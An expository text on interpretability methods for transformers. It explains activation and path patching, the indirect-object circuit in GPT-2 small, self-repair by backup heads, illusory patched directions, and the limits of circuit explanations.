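Activation patching replaces part of one run with the same part of another. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give this example:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the output of one component, such as an attention head.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but insert the saved output.
3. Check whether the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome".

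It is also possible to patch a single direction. If $v$ is a vector of length 1, and $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the component's outputs in the two runs, the patched output is

$$h_B + (v\cdot h_A - v\cdot h_B)\,v$$

Everything after the patch recomputes, so the result combines every route from that component to the answer. Path patching isolates one route, for example from an early head to the query of a later one:

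1. Run the model on the original and the alternative input, and save all the heads' outputs.
2. Run the original again with the early head's output from the alternative input. Freeze every other head at its original output, and let the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, recompute.
3. Save the query that the later head would now receive.
4. Run the original once more, insert only that query, and let everything after it recompute.

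Freezing the attention patterns instead fixes the attention weights and lets the values change. The researcher saves every head's weights from the original run, changes a hidden state, and runs the model with the saved weights in place of the new ones. If the change no longer affects the output, it had acted by changing the attention weights. If the effect remains, the change reached the output through the values or by a route outside attention. The effect through the weights and the effect through other routes needn't add up to the whole effect, for the same reason as when a researcher transfers weights and values separately.

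### Exchanging two positions

The design in this part is an illustration, not a reported experiment. It tests whether a network aligns by position or by content by exchanging the temporal components of two encoder positions on the key side only:

$$k_1' = k_1 - \mu_1 + \mu_2 \qquad\qquad k_2' = k_2 - \mu_2 + \mu_1$$

The values stay the same. If alignment depends on position, attention should follow the exchanged component to the other word, whereas if it depends on content, attention should stay with the original word.

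The two small networks from the decomposition example show the difference. For the input AB, the encoder states are (1, 1) for A and (−1, −1) for B, where the first entry encodes position and the second encodes the letter. After the exchange, the keys are (−1, 1) for A and (1, −1) for B. The table covers the first output step and adds a third network that uses position and letter equally.

| Network | Decoder state | Scores for A and B before | Scores after | Weight on A before | Weight after |
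|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positional | (2, 0) | 2, −2 | −2, 2 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| Content | (0, 2) | 2, −2 | 2, −2 | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| Mixed | (1, 1) | 2, −2 | 0, 0 | 0.982 | 0.500 |

We can compute these scores from the nine products without running the network, because each score is linear in the key. We only need to run it to see the output. The positional network should now output 2 1 instead of 1 2, and since the values haven't changed, only the shift in attention could have caused this. If it still output 1 2, the answer would have to come from somewhere else, such as the decoder's own state.

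A more demanding version makes the change further upstream, where the result can't be predicted from the products. In the attention-only network, the researcher could swap two position vectors before the encoder, compute the keys from the result, and keep the values from the original run. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, study a transformer that would suit this test well because its position vectors are supplied to the queries and keys but not to the values.

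A vector common to all positions can inflate the temporal share. Exchanging the temporal components also avoids this problem, because both contain that vector and the exchange leaves it unchanged.

### How GPT-2 finds the indirect object

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), the best-known use of path patching on a language model, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Over 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit (the score before softmax) than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the right name's logit was 3.56 higher on average.

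For the alternative inputs, the researchers used the same sentence patterns with three unrelated names, which removes the information about which name occurs twice. They then worked backwards from the output:

- Three heads in layers 9 and 10, which they call name movers, attend from the final "to" to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and copy the name they attend to.
- Four heads in layers 7 and 8 change the name movers' queries. Patching this route moved attention from "Mary" towards the first "John".
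- These four heads attend mainly to the second "John", where still earlier heads have recorded that the name is a repeat.

The bright cell at "Mary" therefore depends on information about John, which a heat map of the name movers doesn't show.

That information could be John's name or the place where it first appeared. To separate the two, the researchers took the four heads' outputs from sentences in which one or both differed and inserted them into the original run. These are the resulting logit differences.

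| Name in the inserted signal | Original position | Opposite position |
|---|---|---|
| John | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| A random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Mary | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the position lowers the logit difference by 4.4 to 4.9, while replacing John with Mary lowers it by about 2, so the name movers attend less to "John" mainly because of its position. This is the closest published experiment to the exchange design, although it replaces whole head outputs, which act on the query side. Inserting outputs from sentences with longer openings made almost no difference (3.57 against 3.56) as long as the two mentions of John were equally far apart. The position signal therefore probably depends on the distance between the mentions rather than on a position counted from the start.

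The account also predicts that repeating the right name will cause mistakes, because the model is supposed to detect the repeated name and avoid it. With an extra sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit, but the control makes the result good evidence that repetition matters.

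The full circuit has 26 heads. Replacing the outputs of all the other heads with averages preserved 87% of the logit difference.

Later work has revised parts of this account. Makelov and colleagues found that a single direction in the hidden state after layer 8 carries much of the position signal, since patching it made the model choose the wrong name in 74.8% of cases. Franco and colleagues found that one of the name movers uses different signals for the two orders of the names. When they grouped the circuits for individual sentences by similarity, GPT-2's circuits fell into two clusters, one for each order, so the original circuit is partly an average of two mechanisms.

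### When other heads compensate

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they called backup name movers, compensated. They suspected that this came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. But in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for it.

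McGrath and colleagues distinguish a layer's direct effect from its total effect. The direct effect is what the layer adds straight to the logit. The total effect is how much the logit changes when they replace the layer's output and let everything after it recompute. When they replaced single attention layers in the middle of the model, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Backups explain only part of this. Suppose a head adds 1 to the correct word's logit and a later layer responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3 even though no other component has replaced the head. Similar cancellation also occurs in ordinary runs. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers write in seven families of language model. In five of them, though not in GPT-2,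 each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had written, with an average cosine of about −0.2. A component that explains a score at one layer may therefore be weaker at the next.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads on general text instead of one task. Compensation was widespread but incomplete, and for the same head it varied greatly from one token to another. They also found that the backup name movers sometimes copy names on ordinary text with no head removed. The backups began copying names too when given the hidden states that the name movers normally receive, so the two groups are less distinct than one would assume from their labels.

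Part of the compensation comes from the normalisation step rather than from other heads. Removing a head usually makes the final hidden state shorter, and normalisation then scales up what remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate this effect at around 30%, but they report it both as a share of the compensation and as a share of the head's direct effect, which are different quantities.

They argue that circuit research can often tolerate compensation because it is usually partial, and a few heads matter so much more than the rest that they still stand out. But Kadem and Zheng warn that removing either of two redundant heads may do little, while removing both does a lot. When testing a claim about an attention pattern, it helps to record the attention weights as well as the output. Later layers can't alter an earlier head's attention within the same run, so the bright cell will still visibly move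 even if those layers restore the answer.

### Patches that open a dormant path

A patch can also change the output through a route that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues show this with a network that simply returns its input. It turns $x$ into the hidden state $(x, 0, x)$ and computes

$$y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

Only the third entry carries the input to the output. The first entry varies but has no effect on $y$, while the second could affect $y$ but is always 0. Suppose we patch from the input 5 into the input 3, along the direction halfway between the first two entries. The hidden state changes from (3, 0, 3) to (4, 1, 3), and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 3 = 5. The patch worked by using variation in the first entry to make the second nonzero, so its success doesn't show that this direction carries the input in the unpatched network.

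They found a similar case in GPT-2, in the feed-forward part of layer 8, which earlier work hadn't found to contribute much to the indirect-object task. A search for the direction with the strongest effect on the answer found one whose patch reduced the logit difference by 46.7%. Patching the whole feed-forward output didn't reduce the difference at all, but increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that can't affect later layers, the reduction fell to 13.5%. The direction in the hidden state after layer 8 passed a corresponding test, with a reduction of 140.7% before and 127.5% after. (Anything above 100% makes the model favour the wrong name on average.)

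One objection is that the labels "illusory" and "genuine" are arbitrary. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the small network, where rotating the hidden entries turns the illusory direction into the genuine one without changing any output. They reply that the same rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix entries from the feed-forward layer with entries from the hidden state, which are separate components. This reply is reasonable if the model's own components are the right units for an explanation, which is also an assumption.

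Directions found by searching for a large effect on the output are most at risk. Temporal components are probably safer because they are averages calculated without using the output, but the same test is worth running on them.

### States outside the normal range

Patching can produce hidden states that no input would produce, and the network's behaviour may then reveal little about how it ordinarily works. The crudest method is to replace a head's output with zeros. Rushing and Nanda tested one head on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. Replacing its output with zeros reduced the scale used in the final normalisation every time. Using the head's average output instead did so in 98.75% of cases, and using its output from unrelated text did so in 90.66%. For another head, zeros sometimes raised the right word's logit, although the head had been supporting that word. Rushing and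 Nanda recommend avoiding zeros, freezing the normalisation, or patching only particular paths.

The choice of replacement also determines what the experiment tests. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues prompted GPT-2 small with text such as "The organization estimates that 50-", which it continues with another number 88.1% of the time. Adding noise to the prompt's number along the paths through one head lowered this rate to 82.5%, but substituting a different number left it almost unchanged, at 88.0%. They suggest that the head helps to recognise that a number is present, whichever number it is. Another possible explanation is that the noise produced something the network had never encountered.

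In the exchange design, giving "twice" the temporal component of the first position would create a key that never occurs, because no command starts with "twice". To avoid this, the researcher can choose pairs of positions where both words occur, and check that the new keys are about as close to real keys as real keys are to each other.

### Several circuits that fit

More than one circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of identical components that decide an output by majority vote. Any set containing a majority of them always gives the right output, so a sufficiency test can't distinguish between these sets.

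Wang and colleagues found that a smaller version of their circuit, which left out the backup heads and some others, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while their 26-head circuit missed it by 0.46. They therefore also tested completeness, by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checking whether the two still behaved alike. Removing random sets or whole groups of heads showed that the smaller circuit was less complete. But both circuits failed badly when the researchers searched for the sets of heads whose removal produced the largest gap between circuit and model. For the larger circuit, that gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

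Circuits found by automatic search may also be unstable. Franco and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis in which Méloux, Portet and Peyrard report that one widely used method can produce circuits that vary greatly in structure.

A familiar explanation may also cover only a small part of the behaviour. In the usual account of induction, one head copies information about the preceding token and a later head matches it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues kept only the paths this account needs in their two-layer transformer and measured how much of the two induction heads' effect on prediction error remained.

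| Paths included | Effect explained |
|---|---|
| The usual account | 28.2% |
| Plus other first-layer heads reading the same positions | 48.6% |
| Plus matches of up to three tokens | 55.2% |
| Plus one head's tendency to repeat earlier words | 73.5% |

The usual account isn't wrong, but in this model most of the heads' effect depends on paths it leaves out.

### Attribution without intervention

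Path patching needs a separate intervention for each connection, so researchers have looked for methods that need less computation. Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026) present UNPACK in *Every Component is a Lookup*. It traces credit backwards through queries, keys and values after a single run of the model. They tested it on three connections in the indirect-object circuit. The expected earlier heads appeared among the 100 strongest contributors in at least 95% of traces, with median ranks between 1 and 3.

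This agrees impressively well with the patching results, but the researchers already knew whether to look at queries, keys or values for each connection. They acknowledge that finding the relevant contributions without this knowledge is an open problem, and they describe the method as a complement to intervention.

In every trace, UNPACK found heads that detect repeated names among the main contributors to the induction heads' queries at the second "John", with a median rank of 1. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is how the repetition signal reaches the induction heads. But Wang and colleagues had used path patching to look for heads that influence the induction heads through these queries, and found no significant effect on the answer. Both results can be right, because a high-ranking contribution to a query may be too small to change the induction heads' attention, or may change it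 without changing the answer. Patching that contribution and recording the induction heads' attention weights would distinguish these possibilities.
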